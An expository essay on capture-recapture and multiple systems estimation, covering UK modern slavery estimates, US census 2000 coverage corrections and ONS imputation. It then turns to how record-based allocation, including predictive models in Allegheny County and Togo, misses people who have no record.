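In 2014 the UK government estimated that the country had between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery, a term that covers forced labour, trafficking and similar abuses. The estimate was part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. The statistician Bernard Silverman produced it using lists from the police, local authorities, charities and other bodies. In a version with five lists, only 221 of the 2,744 people listed appeared on more than one list.

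Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues reanalysed these data in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2019). Silverman and two co-authors had started with a model that treated the lists as independent, then added links between pairs of lists where the data showed significant evidence of them. This gave an estimate of 11,313 victims, with an interval of 9,889 to 13,063. Whitehead and colleagues started with every link between two or three lists and removed those that did not improve the model enough. Their estimate was 5,552, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485. The two intervals do not overlap, although both procedures are standard.

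One problem is that the published interval ignored the uncertainty in choosing the links. When Whitehead and colleagues included all ten links between pairs of lists, the estimate hardly changed, at 11,233, but the interval widened to between 6,155 and 20,761. They then simulated 10,000 datasets in which the true number of unseen victims was 8,432. The original procedure estimated 12,193 on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true number only 39.1% of the time.

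They also tested what happens when the analyst leaves out real links among three lists. The true number of unseen victims in these datasets was 648, but the original procedure estimated 12,782 on average, and almost none of its intervals contained the true number. This shows that the procedure can fail completely, but not that it did so in the UK. The figure of 648 came from a model so unstable that its interval for the total ran from 2,751 to 64,373.

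Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, had already acknowledged that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that other ways of choosing a model might select one of them. Silverman proposed a Bayesian method, which combines the data with prior beliefs about the links, and found it stable on four datasets. Whitehead and colleagues were unconvinced because the method ruled out links among three lists from the start, so no data could have changed that assumption.

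They suggested that governments stop estimating the total and instead track the recorded number, 2,744 in this case, over time and across regions. A recorded number is easy to understand, but it also rises when the police look harder. In reply, *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) defended the method. A similar dispute arose in the 1820s, when the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet recommended a similar method for censuses and gave it up after a critic questioned its assumptions.

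Binette and Steorts tested such estimates against known totals. In one test, the known total was the 94 people on the local authorities' list, 40 of whom were also on other lists. The researchers set the local authorities' list aside and used the overlaps between the other lists for those 40 people to estimate the total, which should have come to 94. They ran 11 such tests with data from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia.

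A refined version of the UK procedure, which allows for the uncertainty in choosing links, did best. Its estimates were typically about 14% too low, and 90% of its intervals contained the true value. A latent class model's estimates were typically about 40% too low, and 60% of its intervals contained the true value. Assuming that all the lists were independent worked about as well as most of the alternatives.

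Binette and Steorts called the results highly encouraging, but explained why they may not apply to real estimates. Everyone in a test was on at least one list, which is how the researchers knew the total. No test of this kind can include a victim whom a trafficker hides from every agency, and such a victim may differ greatly from one whom a local authority has found. The datasets were also small, with at most 23 people on more than one of the remaining lists.

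The UK has still not settled the question. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) lists five estimates made between 2014 and 2023, which range from 8,300 to 136,000, partly because they use different definitions. It recommends estimates from overlapping lists as the cheapest and least biased option for slavery as a whole. Researchers at the Rights Lab in Nottingham wrote the report, and Silverman also worked there when he defended the method in 2019. When several agencies refer the same person, the Home Office merges the referrals into one record, which removes the overlap the method needs. The report recommends that the Home Office keep each referral and its source.

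### How the 2000 census estimate changed sign

The US Census Bureau has far better data than anyone studying slavery, but it first estimated a large undercount in the 2000 census and later revised that to an overcount. The census counted 281.4 million people. A follow-up survey of about 300,000 homes suggested a net undercount of 1.18%, or roughly 3.3 million people. Mulry's *Summary of Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation for the U.S. Census 2000* describes how the Bureau considered adjusting the census three times and each time decided not to.

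In March 2001, the U.S. Census Bureau had to decide whether to adjust the figures that states use to redraw electoral districts. Demographic analysis suggested that the census had counted 0.7% too many people. When analysts doubled their assumption about net undocumented immigration, the estimate became an undercount of 0.3%, still well below the survey's. According to the Bureau's *Summary of Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation for Census 2000* (2006), the two methods had agreed to within 0.2 percentage points in 1980 and 1990. The Bureau could not explain the difference before the deadline, so it left the figures unadjusted.

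Over the next few months, staff found that much of the error was in the survey. The Bureau had scanned the names on census forms for the first time, which let a computer search the whole country for people counted twice. The survey team had looked for matches only in and around the sample blocks.

Suppose a student lives at college in Texas, where the census counts her, and her parents in Ohio also list her on their census form. If the survey includes her parents' home, staff find her on the form and mark the entry as correct, although it is a duplicate. Now suppose her parents leave her off the census form but tell the survey interviewer that she lives with them. Staff find no census entry for her in Ohio and conclude that the census missed her, although it counted her in Texas. Both mistakes raise the estimated population. The computer search found possible census entries elsewhere for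 2.84 million people whom survey staff had not matched to an entry near home.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Report of the Executive Steering Committee for Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation Policy* (October 2001) concluded that the survey had overstated the net undercount by at least 3 million people. The Bureau decided not to adjust the census for other purposes, such as weighting its surveys. A preliminary revision put the net undercount at 0.06%. Staff also corrected the demographic analysis, mainly by allowing for more immigration, which brought its estimate of the undercount to 0.12%.

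The final revision found 5.8 million duplicates and a net overcount of 0.49%, or 1.3 million people. No survey of this kind had found an overcount for the whole country before. By these figures, the census omitted at least 4.5 million people but counted even more people twice. If the Bureau had adjusted the census in March 2001, it would have added 3.3 million people to a count that was already 1.3 million too high.

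The Bureau then considered using the final revision to correct its yearly population estimates, and declined for the third time. The revision showed a slight overcount of children under ten, while demographic analysis, which draws on good birth records for that age group, showed an undercount of 2.56%. Staff also doubted some of the results for small towns.

Another concern was how the revision corrected for correlation bias. The Bureau assumed that the survey was right about women, and raised the number of men until the ratio of men to women matched demographic analysis. If births and deaths imply 95 men for every 100 women in a group and the survey finds 88, the correction adds about 8% to the number of men. The largest correction was 10%, for Black men aged 30 to 49. Demographic analysis separated only Black people from everyone else, so Hispanic men got the same correction as White men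 of their age. The Bureau made no correction for women or children.

### When a partial correction moves the wrong way

Defenders of estimation have a good reply to much of this. The independence assumption usually fails in a known direction. *A probability model for census adjustment* (Freedman, Stark and Wachter, 2001) describes how correlation bias makes the estimated total too low. If the true odds ratio in the homelessness example is 3, the estimate of 1,000 people is 400 too low, but it still gives a city a more accurate number to plan for than the 800 names on the lists, which is 600 too low.

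The 1990 census seems to support this reply. That year's survey estimated a net undercount of 1.61%, or about 4.0 million people. *The Fifth Cell* (Wachter and Freedman, 2000) estimated that another 3 million were missing from both the census and the adjusted counts. Taken at face value, these figures mean that adjusting the census would have added 4 million people and still missed 3 million, which is much better than missing all 7 million.

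But Wachter and Freedman also criticised the survey for errors that made the undercount look too large. Population Reference Bureau (2000) reports that they thought these errors might account for half of the estimated undercount. If so, about 2 million of the people added did not correspond to anyone the census had missed. The two errors would partly cancel in the national total, but not necessarily for any particular group.

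The reply fails when a count contains many wrongful inclusions. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, and its census counts 940 of them and includes 50 duplicates, for a total of 990. If the follow-up survey were independent, 94% of the people it found would match the census, and the estimate would be 940 / 0.94 = 1,000. But people who avoid the census also tend to avoid the survey, so 96% match and the estimate is 979. The corrected figure is 21 people short, while the census was only 10 short. Mulry describes this danger for the 2000 census. In earlier censuses, omissions had far outnumbered wrongful inclusions, so an estimate that ignored correlation bias raised the count, but not by enough. With many duplicates, such an estimate could lower a count that was already too low.

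If staff do not notice the duplicates, the estimate for the town becomes 990 / 0.96, or about 1,031. This is too high, even though correlation bias still lowers it. The first estimate for the 2000 census was also too high.

Linkage errors can do the same. Suppose the benefit file and the shelter register are independent and the true total is 1,000, but the software misses 60 of the 300 matches. The lists then appear to contain 860 different people, which is 140 too few. The capture-recapture estimate is 600 × 500 / 240 = 1,250, which is 250 too many, so the city would have been closer using the raw count.

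Some people are easier for every organisation to find than others. Binette and Steorts proved that, if this is the only reason the lists are related, a two-list estimate is always too low in a large population, but the usual estimate from three or more lists can be too high or too low. In one of their examples, three-quarters of the population are on no list and people differ moderately in how easy they are to find. The estimate is about half the true total. Adding a third list reduces the error considerably, but going from three to six makes almost no difference.

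### What makes an estimate easier to defend

The most useful list to add is often one made in a different way from the others. For young children, birth certificates can be that list. The Census Bureau's experimental 2020 census from administrative records found many people whose addresses census takers never visited. In Kosovo, the exhumation list did not depend on interviews with surviving relatives.

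Lists drawn from different kinds of sources are not necessarily independent, so an analyst still has to find out how each one was compiled. Pairing the Kosovo exhumations with each of the three interview lists gives totals of about 6,800 to 7,200, well below 9,691, possibly because investigators dug where witnesses had reported killings.

Counting people who have no chance of being on the existing lists requires a list that can include them. Suppose a free clinic in the city registers patients without asking about legal residence, and 150 of the 500 people whom the other services turn away have used it. The city now knows of at least 950 homeless adults instead of 800. To estimate how many of the 500 the clinic has missed, the city needs another list that can include them, such as a church's register of people who receive food parcels.

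Analysts can also choose an assumption that is easier to explain. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, show that two lists need to be independent only among people whom all the other lists missed, after allowing for characteristics such as age and place. With the three lists of deaths in Gaza, one could assume that the family survey and the obituaries were independent among deaths no hospital recorded. Without allowing for any characteristics, this gives 5,104 × 1,469 / 351, or about 21,400 unrecorded deaths. Assuming instead that the hospital and survey lists were independent among deaths without an obituary gives about 50,400. Both assumptions are simple enough that someone who knows how families reported deaths could judge them, and might well reject one.

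When several assumptions are plausible, analysts can publish bounds instead of one number. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy give a method for calculating them when the lists depart from independence by a stated amount. If the city can defend only the claim that being on one list does not make a person less likely to be on the other, it can still say there are at least about 1,000 homeless adults. That lower bound is subject to sampling error, and it holds only if the city has removed wrongful inclusions and linked the names correctly. If the city can also argue that the odds ratio is no higher than 3 and that everyone had some chance of being on a list, the range is 1,000 to 1,400.

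A range may be enough to make a decision. Suppose the city will open another shelter if more than 150 homeless adults are on neither list. Any odds ratio above 0.75 justifies the shelter, so officials don't need to know whether the true ratio is 1 or 3. If they would open it only for more than 500 people, the ratio has to be above 2.5, and they should find out more before spending the money.

Fieldwork is the most direct way to find out. The city could thoroughly search randomly chosen places, including car parks, woods and stairwells, and look up everyone it finds in both lists. Of 100 people found, about 20 should be on neither list if the odds ratio is 1, about 33 if it is 2 and about 43 if it is 3. A sample of that size would distinguish fairly well between odds ratios of 1 and 3, but not between 2 and 3.

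Interviewing people again can catch errors in the sources themselves. After the 2000 census, the Census Bureau reinterviewed people who had said in the survey that they had moved in since census day, and 37% now said they had not moved. Expert staff also checked the records that the computer had identified as duplicates and agreed that about 95% of them were.

These checks improve an estimate only for people fieldworkers can reach. Someone who sleeps on a different friend's sofa each week may be on neither list and in none of the places the city searches. The search then misses people the lists also miss, so the share of people it finds on neither list will be too low.

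## What a corrected count can and cannot change

Even a perfect estimate of how many people the lists miss is only a total, which an allocator can use to divide money or services among areas but not to rank individuals.

Suppose a survey shows that districts A and B each have 1,000 residents, although the records hold 950 people in A and 700 in B. The government can now split its $1,000,000 grant equally, which gives B $75,758 more than a split by recorded population would. It can also estimate need by weighting the records, so that each recorded resident counts as 1,000/950 people, or 1.05, in A and 1,000/700, or 1.43, in B.

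| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded people in need | 190 | 150 |
| Weighted estimate of need | 200 | 214 |
| True need | 200 | 250 |
| Support places, split by recorded need | 112 | 88 |
| Support places, split by weighted need | 97 | 103 |
| Places that unrecorded people can get | 0 | 0 |

The clinic moves from A to B, where it should be. The estimate for B is still 36 people too low, because B's unrecorded residents are needier than its recorded ones.

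Weighting also splits the 200 support places more fairly between the districts, but B's 15 extra places all go to recorded residents. The 100 unrecorded people in need, who justified the extra places, still have no chance of getting one because they have no row for the allocator to rank. Recorded people in need now have a 69% chance of a place in B and a 51% chance in A.

The extra grant money may not reach unrecorded residents either. If B spends its $75,758 on a clinic that treats anyone, they benefit. If B divides it among the 150 recorded people in need, each gets $505 and unrecorded residents get nothing.

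### When weighting gives the right answer

Weighting works when the recorded people in a group resemble the unrecorded ones. Otherwise the estimate of need falls short by

number of unrecorded people × (their rate of need − the rate among recorded people),

added up over all the groups. For B as a single group, this is 300 × (33.3% − 21.4%), or 36 people.

An agency can shrink the error by choosing better groups. For example, B might have 400 residents who work for cash, 40% of whom are in need, and 600 others, 15% of whom are in need. The records hold 180 of the cash workers and 520 of the others. If the agency weights each group separately, the 72 recorded cash workers in need stand for 160 people and the 78 others in need stand for 90. The total is 250, the true number. To do this, the agency must know which people in its records work for cash and learn from a survey that B has 400 such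 workers.

The method fails if the records contain no cash workers, because the weight would be 400/0. If the agency then used the other 600 residents to represent everyone, it would estimate that 150 people were in need instead of 250.

A predictive model has the same limit. Developers can give poorly covered groups more weight in its training data, but this only changes the emphasis on patterns already in the data. Suppose most recorded people in B who moved house three times last year were students, few of whom needed help, while most unrecorded people who moved that often had been evicted. A model trained on the records will learn that frequent moves are a sign of low need, and giving the students more weight will make the error worse. If an evicted family later registers, the model may rank it near the bottom. Developers need data on some evicted families to train the model on the right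 pattern.

### Filling the gap with copied households

Some statistics offices correct the individual records of a census as well as its totals. In England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) follows the census with a coverage survey, links the two and uses capture-recapture to estimate each local authority's population. It then adds records for the people it estimates the census missed. In 2021, ONS did this by copying "donor" households that had responded in the same local authority, until the numbers of households and people matched its estimates. ONS uses only the adjusted data for its official figures, partly because most users could not correct for the missing people themselves.

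With the copies added, the file matches the estimated population, so researchers can make tables from it without applying weights. But each copy contains invented details. The estimates support the number of young men added in a city, but not the job, health or housing recorded for any one of them. In 2011, ONS also added missed people to households it had counted. In 2021 it added only whole households, so a baby left off her parents' form can appear in the totals only as part of a copied family.

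Copying recorded people cannot show that unrecorded people differ from recorded ones. If the government fills the gap in B with 300 copies of randomly chosen recorded residents, about 64 of the copies will be in need, but 100 of the missing people are. The estimate for B is again 214, because copying a record has the same effect as giving it more weight.

Imputation can also make a count look more complete than the fieldwork behind it, because adding an imputed person lowers the net undercount even though no one has found the person who was missed. The National Research Council's *The 2000 Census* (2004) reports that the US census contained 5.8 million wholly imputed people in 2000, up from 1.9 million in 1990. They made up a larger share of minorities, renters and children than of groups that censuses had usually counted well. The council therefore examined imputation as one possible explanation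 for the narrower differences in net undercount between groups in 2000.

An allocator that ranks people should not treat copies as applicants. If the government added copies in both districts and drew 200 names at random from everyone shown as in need, about 36 places would go to people who do not exist. The government could instead reserve those places for people without a record.

### Whether a correction holds in a small town

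To correct the count for a single town, the US Census Bureau relies on the synthetic assumption, that everyone in a demographic group has the same coverage rate wherever they live. It divides each group's estimated population by its census count to get a correction factor, then calculates

corrected count for a town = Σ (people in the group whom the census counted there) × (the group's factor).

For 1990, the Bureau used nearly 1,400 groups. One consisted of Black males aged 10 to 19 in rented homes in the central cities of large metropolitan areas in the South Atlantic states. A boy in that group got the same adjustment factor in Georgia as in Florida.

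*Heterogeneity and Census Adjustment for the Intercensal Base* (Freedman and Wachter, 1994) tested the assumption on 1990 census data and found that variation within the groups was "quite large". *Measuring Local Heterogeneity with 1990 U.S. Census Data* (Wachter and Freedman, 2000) measured that variation for areas of roughly 10,000 people. No survey could measure the undercount itself in areas that small, so the paper used four signs that an area was hard to count, in a sample of about 12 million people. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points.

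| Share of people who | Between areas, within a group | Between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lived in a building with several homes | 22.3 | 23.7 |
| Did not post back their census form | 10.7 | 12.0 |
| Had at least one key detail imputed | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Had their whole record imputed | 2.3 | 0.7 |

On the first three measures, places differed within a group about as much as the groups differed from each other. On the fourth, they differed three times as much. Interviewing more people would not help much, because when an agency applies one rate to every area,

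average squared error = variance between areas + (error in the group's rate)²,

and a larger survey reduces only the last term. The Bureau put the typical sampling error of its 1990 factors at 2.0%, below all four local figures in the table. Its published margins of error for local counts included the sampling error but left out the variation between areas.

This is strong evidence against the synthetic assumption but weaker evidence against correcting the census. The four measures are only stand-ins for the undercount. Across groups, the Bureau's correction factors correlated at 0.60 with the share of people who did not return their forms, but at only 0.07 with the share who had a detail imputed. Local variation also makes the uncorrected count wrong. Wachter and Freedman themselves concluded that nobody yet had a basis for saying which local counts were more accurate.

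The National Research Council's *Measuring a Changing Nation* (1999) had already made the case for correction. Its panel agreed that the synthetic assumption was "clearly false", but argued that what mattered was whether the corrected counts were worse than the uncorrected ones. It gave an example of three areas where the census counts 180 people from one group and a survey puts the true number at 192. The synthetic method spreads the extra 12 people in proportion to the census counts. In the worst case, all 12 live in the smallest area:

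| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 30 | 60 | 90 | 180 |
| Corrected count | 32 | 64 | 96 | 192 |
| Truth | 42 | 60 | 90 | 192 |

The panel measured total error by squaring each area's error, dividing the square by the area's true population and adding up the results. The correction still reduces this total, from 3.43 to 3.05.

The result depends on that choice of measure. The simple sum of the errors is 12 people for the census and 20 for the corrected count. The correction also leaves each area's share of the total unchanged. Area 1 should get 21.9% of any money allocated by population, but it gets 16.7% with or without the correction. As the panel itself noted, most important uses of the census divide a fixed amount, so shares matter more than counts.

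A correction can change shares only when an area's mix of groups differs from that of other areas. PRB's *Why Not Adjust the U.S. Census?* (2008) reports Wachter's related point that cities gain from a correction only if their undercount is much larger than elsewhere. If a city's undercount is 4% and everyone else's is 3%, correcting both raises the city's share by only about 1%.

The two sides were closer on when a correction is likely to help. The panel cited a rule of thumb from Wolter and Causey that correcting a group's count is worthwhile if the relative error of the estimate is smaller than the group's true undercount rate. With an error of 1.4%, correcting a 5% undercount would probably help and correcting a 1% undercount would not. The rule assumes the estimate is right on average, which the panel said was clearly untrue. Freedman, Wachter and colleagues (1993) thought the methods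 might be accurate enough to correct a large undercount, but could easily make the data worse if the undercount was small.

They differed more over people whom neither the census nor the survey could reach. The panel estimated that these people numbered fewer than 2 million in 1990, compared with about 9 million omissions overall. It found no evidence that they were concentrated where the measured undercount was small, and argued that it would be unreasonable to ignore the measured undercount because of an unmeasured one that was probably smaller.

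The U.S. Census Bureau's *Decision on Intercensal Population Estimates* (2003) shows how much the unmeasured part can matter. The Bureau's revised survey put the net undercount of Hispanic people in the 2000 census at 0.42% without a correction for correlation bias, and at 0.71% with the correction the Bureau chose. If Hispanic people had the same correlation bias as Black people, the undercount would have been 3.17%. The Bureau thought this figure might be plausible, because immigrants without papers may avoid both a census and a survey.

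By 2003, the national undercount had turned into an overcount, and the Bureau had to decide whether to correct the starting point for its later population estimates for about 39,000 counties, towns and townships. About $200 billion a year in federal money depended partly on those estimates. The Bureau accepted that a correction might improve accuracy on average, but could not be confident that it would do so for places as small as many of those in its published estimates. It expected synthetic errors to matter most in places with fewer than 25,000 people, which made up 94% of incorporated places.

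The results for small towns also looked odd. The revised survey implied that the census had overcounted by at least 2% in 35% of all incorporated places, and in 51% of those with fewer than 1,000 people. The Bureau suspected that its method had produced some of the extreme figures. Its estimates of wrongful inclusions took into account whether a neighbour or other outsider had answered for a household, but its estimates of omissions could not. In a town where census takers had relied heavily on neighbours, the method could therefore deduct many wrongful inclusions without accounting for an unusually high number of omissions.

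The Bureau's caution was reasonable for a town of 800 people but is less convincing as a rule for every area, because leaving a count uncorrected means treating it as accurate for every group, which is also false. ONS corrects the counts for its local authorities, most of which are far larger than a small American town, and says the results are generally more accurate than the raw counts.

The US Census Bureau has since departed from using census figures alone, though for a practical reason. According to its *Annual Updates to the Data and Methodology Used to Produce Population Estimates* (2026), the detailed 2020 files were late, so it built a "blended base" from the census, its earlier estimates and demographic analysis. The bureau reports that its 2025 estimates were the first to use the 2020 census's full detail on age, sex, race and Hispanic origin.

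### How much money moves

In *Effects of Census Accuracy on Apportionment of Congress* (2015), Seeskin and Spencer simulated how errors in state population figures would affect 140 federal programmes that together distributed about $446 billion in 2007. They studied 18 of them and scaled up the results. With a typical error of 1% per state, overpayments and underpayments added up to about $2 billion a year, less than 0.5% of the money distributed. With a typical error of 4%, the total was about $8 billion.

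More than half of this was Medicaid. The federal government pays a share of each state's costs equal to

1 − 0.45 × (state income per head / national income per head)²,

with a minimum of 50% and a maximum of 83%. If a census misses people, the state's income per head looks too high and its share falls. Take a state that spends $10 billion on Medicaid and appears to have 90% of the national income per head. It gets 63.6% of its costs. If the census missed 2% of its residents, it should get 65.0%, so the error costs it about $144 million a year. A state at 120% of national income gets the minimum of 50% with or without the missing people.

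A corrected count would not have changed how three of the 18 programmes, including highway construction and cash assistance for poor families, divided their money, because they had fixed each state's share according to past payments. For the 2020 census, Nextgov's *2020 Census May Have Missed More Than 1.6M Residents* (2021) reports an Urban Institute simulation in which a complete count would have brought Texas more than $247 million in additional Medicaid money. Minnesota stood to gain $156 million because the census had counted some of its residents more than once.

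School funding uses much smaller areas. Title I, a federal programme for disadvantaged children, gives out part of its money as "basic grants", which came to about $6.5 billion in 2015. According to *Fair Decision Making using Privacy-Protected Data* (2019), each eligible district's share depends on its number of children aged 5 to 17 who are in poverty or whose families receive certain federal aid, multiplied by a factor for school spending in its state.

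In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed, Liu and colleagues (2022) simulated errors in the poverty estimates and recalculated the grants. They also tested the effect of adding random noise to the estimates to protect families' privacy. Ordinary data error deprived districts of $1.06 billion they should have received, and adding the noise raised this loss by only about 5%. The existing errors particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups, though the researchers found that policy changes could reduce this effect.

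The dollar figure depends heavily on the statistical model. Steed and colleagues treated the published estimates as the true values and drew simulated values around them. In *Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"* (2023), Cui, Gong and colleagues objected that the published estimates themselves vary around unknown true values. They tried two methods that account for this by pulling noisy estimates towards a common baseline. One gave a loss of $1.06 billion and the other $2.39 billion. In *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* (2023), Steed and colleagues called the new approach a valuable improvement.

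These simulations mostly treat errors as random, so a district that loses money one year may gain it the next, but a district whose poor children are systematically missing from the data will lose money every year. If its count is corrected, the unrecorded children can benefit as long as they attend school, because the school teaches them whether or not they appear in the data.

### Using a total without names

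An agency that ranks individuals can still use an estimate to set aside places, such as the 49 walk-in places in the earlier example. Dividing them in proportion to unrecorded need would put about 4 in A and 45 in B. If the government assumed that unrecorded people were no needier than recorded ones, it would reserve only 36 places. It therefore needs to estimate their need as well as their number. A network survey could measure that need by asking participants whether they need help and whether they are on the register.

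The agency can also send outreach workers where it expects the largest gap. A team that can register 50 people will find about 10 in need in A or 17 in B. Real agencies have to choose among many places with much less certainty. *Reducing Uncertainty in the American Community Survey through Data-Driven Regionalization* (Spielman and Folch, 2015) found that in over 72% of US census tracts, the survey's margin of error for the number of poor children under five was larger than the estimate.

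Choosing the largest of many noisy estimates also tends to exaggerate the gap. If ten towns each have 100 unrecorded people and the estimates have a standard error of 50, the highest estimate will be about 177 on average. The agency would send its whole team to a town with no more unrecorded people than the others. Combining neighbouring areas, as Spielman and Folch propose, makes the estimates steadier but hides differences within the combined area.

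Synthetic estimates are also a weak guide to outreach because they give two towns with the same mix of groups the same coverage rate, even if one has a street of unlisted garage conversions. An agency would do better to use the estimates to choose a region, then ask local workers where to go within it and keep some visits for randomly chosen places. The random visits would help the agency check whether the estimates were leading it to the right places.

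An agency can report its results as a share of the estimated population instead of its own list. ONS did this for the 2021 census, aiming for responses from 94% of the resident population overall and at least 80% in every local authority. It achieved 97% overall and at least 88% in every authority. Because the minimum applied to each authority separately, high response rates elsewhere could not make up for a low rate in one area.

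If the support programme had to reach at least 40% of everyone in need in each district, it would be clear that it was failing in B, where it reaches only 35%. Reporting results this way would also remove a bad incentive. If outreach workers registered the 100 unrecorded people in need in B, the programme's success rate among people on its list would fall from 59% to 45%, and its managers would look worse for having found them. The rate among everyone in need would stay at 44%. If the government knew only that between 414 and 450 people were in need, it could still report that the programme had reached between 44% and 48% of them.

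## Whether record-based allocators leave out more people than the alternatives

In the two-district example, the support programme misses 56% of the people in need, including 110 it could not have reached because they have no record. This counts against using records only if another way of choosing people would miss fewer.

There is a good case that record-based allocation leaves out fewer people than the alternatives. Most programmes wait for people to apply, which leaves out anyone who has not heard of the programme or has lost the right papers. An agency that searches its own records can at least find people who never asked for help. Staff who decide cases by hand make mistakes too. Allegheny County's call screeners, for example, dismissed one in four of the highest-risk child-welfare cases. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2004 review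 which found that a quarter of the programmes aimed at poor people in low-income countries gave more to richer households than to poorer ones.

An algorithm can search records for people who need a benefit they don't receive, but it can find them only if they are in the records for some other reason. *Applying Machine Learning Methods to Enhance the Distribution of Social Services* (Sankaran, Garcia-Olano and colleagues, 2017) describes a model built to do this for Mexico's social development agency. The agency had a register of everyone who received a benefit, but most of them had never answered its detailed survey of household needs. The model used the register and census data to estimate whether each household lacked schooling, health care, enough food or other basics. It could identify a family that received one benefit and needed another, but not a family that received none. The researchers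 had survey answers for about 18 million people on the register, but dropped everyone whose address did not identify a locality, which left 7.4 million. Their tests therefore give little evidence of how well the model works for the people they dropped.

### How to count the people a method misses

Evaluators usually compare methods by their exclusion error, the share of people in need who get nothing:

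exclusion error = people in need who get nothing / everyone in need.

Which method reaches more people in need depends on whether the comparison includes people without records. Earlier examples assumed that the records identify need perfectly. Suppose instead that the government uses a less accurate model, which gives 150 of the 200 places to people in need and the other 50 to people who are not. Committees of neighbours would give 165 places to people in need, 45 of whom have no record. The committees would reach more people in need overall, but the model would reach more of those who have records, 150 compared with 120.

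| | Model | Committees |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded people in need who get a place | 150 | 120 |
| Unrecorded people in need who get a place | 0 | 45 |
| Exclusion error among the 340 recorded people in need | 56% | 65% |
| Exclusion error among all 450 people in need | 67% | 63% |

An evaluator who took a sample from the records would prefer the model, and one who took a sample from the districts would prefer the committees. If a method cannot reach unrecorded people at all, its exclusion error among everyone is

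1 − *c* × *r*,

where *c* is the share of people in need who have a record and *r* is the share of those people whom the method reaches.

The overall error rate can also hide who is left out. The earlier lottery, open to anyone who declared a need, would miss 67% of people in need, compared with 56% for a perfect ranked list. But an unrecorded person in need would have a one-in-three chance of a place in the lottery and no chance under the list. Evaluators therefore need to report the error rate for unrecorded people separately.

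### Rental assistance in Allegheny County

Tenants in Allegheny County who receive an eviction notice can call a helpline to ask for rental assistance. Staff check whether callers appear to qualify and put them on a waiting list, which the county works through in order. The wait can last months, and landlords evict some tenants before their turn comes.

*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, developed with the county, that starts from court records instead of applications. For each month, the model covered everyone with a recent eviction case who was not already homeless. It used about 7,000 details from court, housing, health and benefit files to estimate each person's chance of using a homelessness service, such as a shelter, within a year. It then picked the 100 people at highest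 risk, because the county could help about 100 people a month.

In each monthly group, about 75 people became homeless within a year. About 50 of them had neither applied for rental assistance nor received it, so the existing system had missed them completely. The researchers compared three ways of choosing 100 people to contact:

| Method | Share of the missed group found | People found, out of 50 |
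|---|---|---|
| Model | 28% | 14 |
| Most recently homeless first | 23% | 11 or 12 |
| Random choice | 4% | 2 |

This is strong evidence for the defenders' main claim, but most of the gain came from contacting people who had not applied and from knowing who had been homeless before. The model found only two or three more people a month than a rule that staff could apply by sorting a spreadsheet.

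The county could also get that gain by helping more people. If helping each extra person on the simple rule's list did as much good as helping each of the first 100, about 22 extra places would match the model. The real number would be somewhat higher, because the extra people would be at lower risk. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) treat wider data coverage, better prediction and more places as rival uses of one budget. A planner has divided the budget well only if the last dollar spent on each does the same amount of good. In a simplified model they discuss, adding places is worth far more than improving predictions when a programme can serve only a small share of the population. But they cite a 2025 study by Mashiat and colleagues in which choosing individuals for eviction-prevention outreach worked much better than choosing neighbourhoods,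 so individual records can be useful.

Vajiac and colleagues also tested their model on live data. In September 2022 they produced a list of 100 people, which the county did not use to decide whom to help. Over the next year, 22 of them used homelessness services, and 17 of those 22 had neither asked for rental assistance nor received it.

The model did much worse for people with thin records. It identified 55% of the people who became homeless after an earlier spell of homelessness, but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time, although the two groups were about the same size. Past homelessness and mental-health crises were among its best predictors, so it rated families with no history of either as low risk. The helpline tends to serve people who have never been homeless. In one month's data, they made up more than 80% of those who received rental assistance. If the county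 replaced the helpline with the model, it would reach more people with long records and fewer with thin ones, so it would do better to keep both.

The model scores only tenants with an eviction filing, so it leaves out people who move when the landlord first threatens them and people who lose a place on a friend's sofa. Its measure of homelessness also counts somebody who sleeps in a car and uses no services as housed. Vajiac and colleagues think this gap matters less in Allegheny County than in warmer places, because most homeless people there use a shelter at some point in the winter. On the night of one count, 83% were in shelters. Even so, the 28% is a share only of people who had an eviction case and later used a service. Nobody has measured what share of all people who lose their homes the model would identify.

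The researchers also caught an error caused by missing ages in the county's files. In an early version of the model, whether a person's age was missing strongly predicted homelessness. Missing ages were filled in when people later used a service, so a known age in the old data could reveal that the person had since come for help. In live use, the model would not have had that information and would have performed worse than it did in testing.

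### Cash transfers by phone in Togo

Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, when it had no register of poor households. It first paid about 510,000 people in and around the capital, Lomé, whose voter roll entries listed informal jobs. Later that year it worked with the charity GiveDirectly to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas.

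Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method they designed for this second phase:

1. **Choose the places.** They ranked the cantons using estimates of wealth from satellite images.
2. **Survey a sample.** They interviewed 8,915 mobile phone users about their households and possessions.
3. **Train a model.** They matched the answers to phone company records and trained a model to predict poverty from people's calls, texts, data use, mobile payments and locations.
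4. **Score everyone.** The model scored all active subscribers, and the programme paid the poorest of those who registered.

The programme could afford to pay 29% of the people who registered. The researchers therefore tested how many of the poorest 29% each method would miss if it also selected 29%. They did this for the rural programme and for an imaginary national one:

| Method | Exclusion error, rural | Exclusion error, national |
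|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest occupation | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
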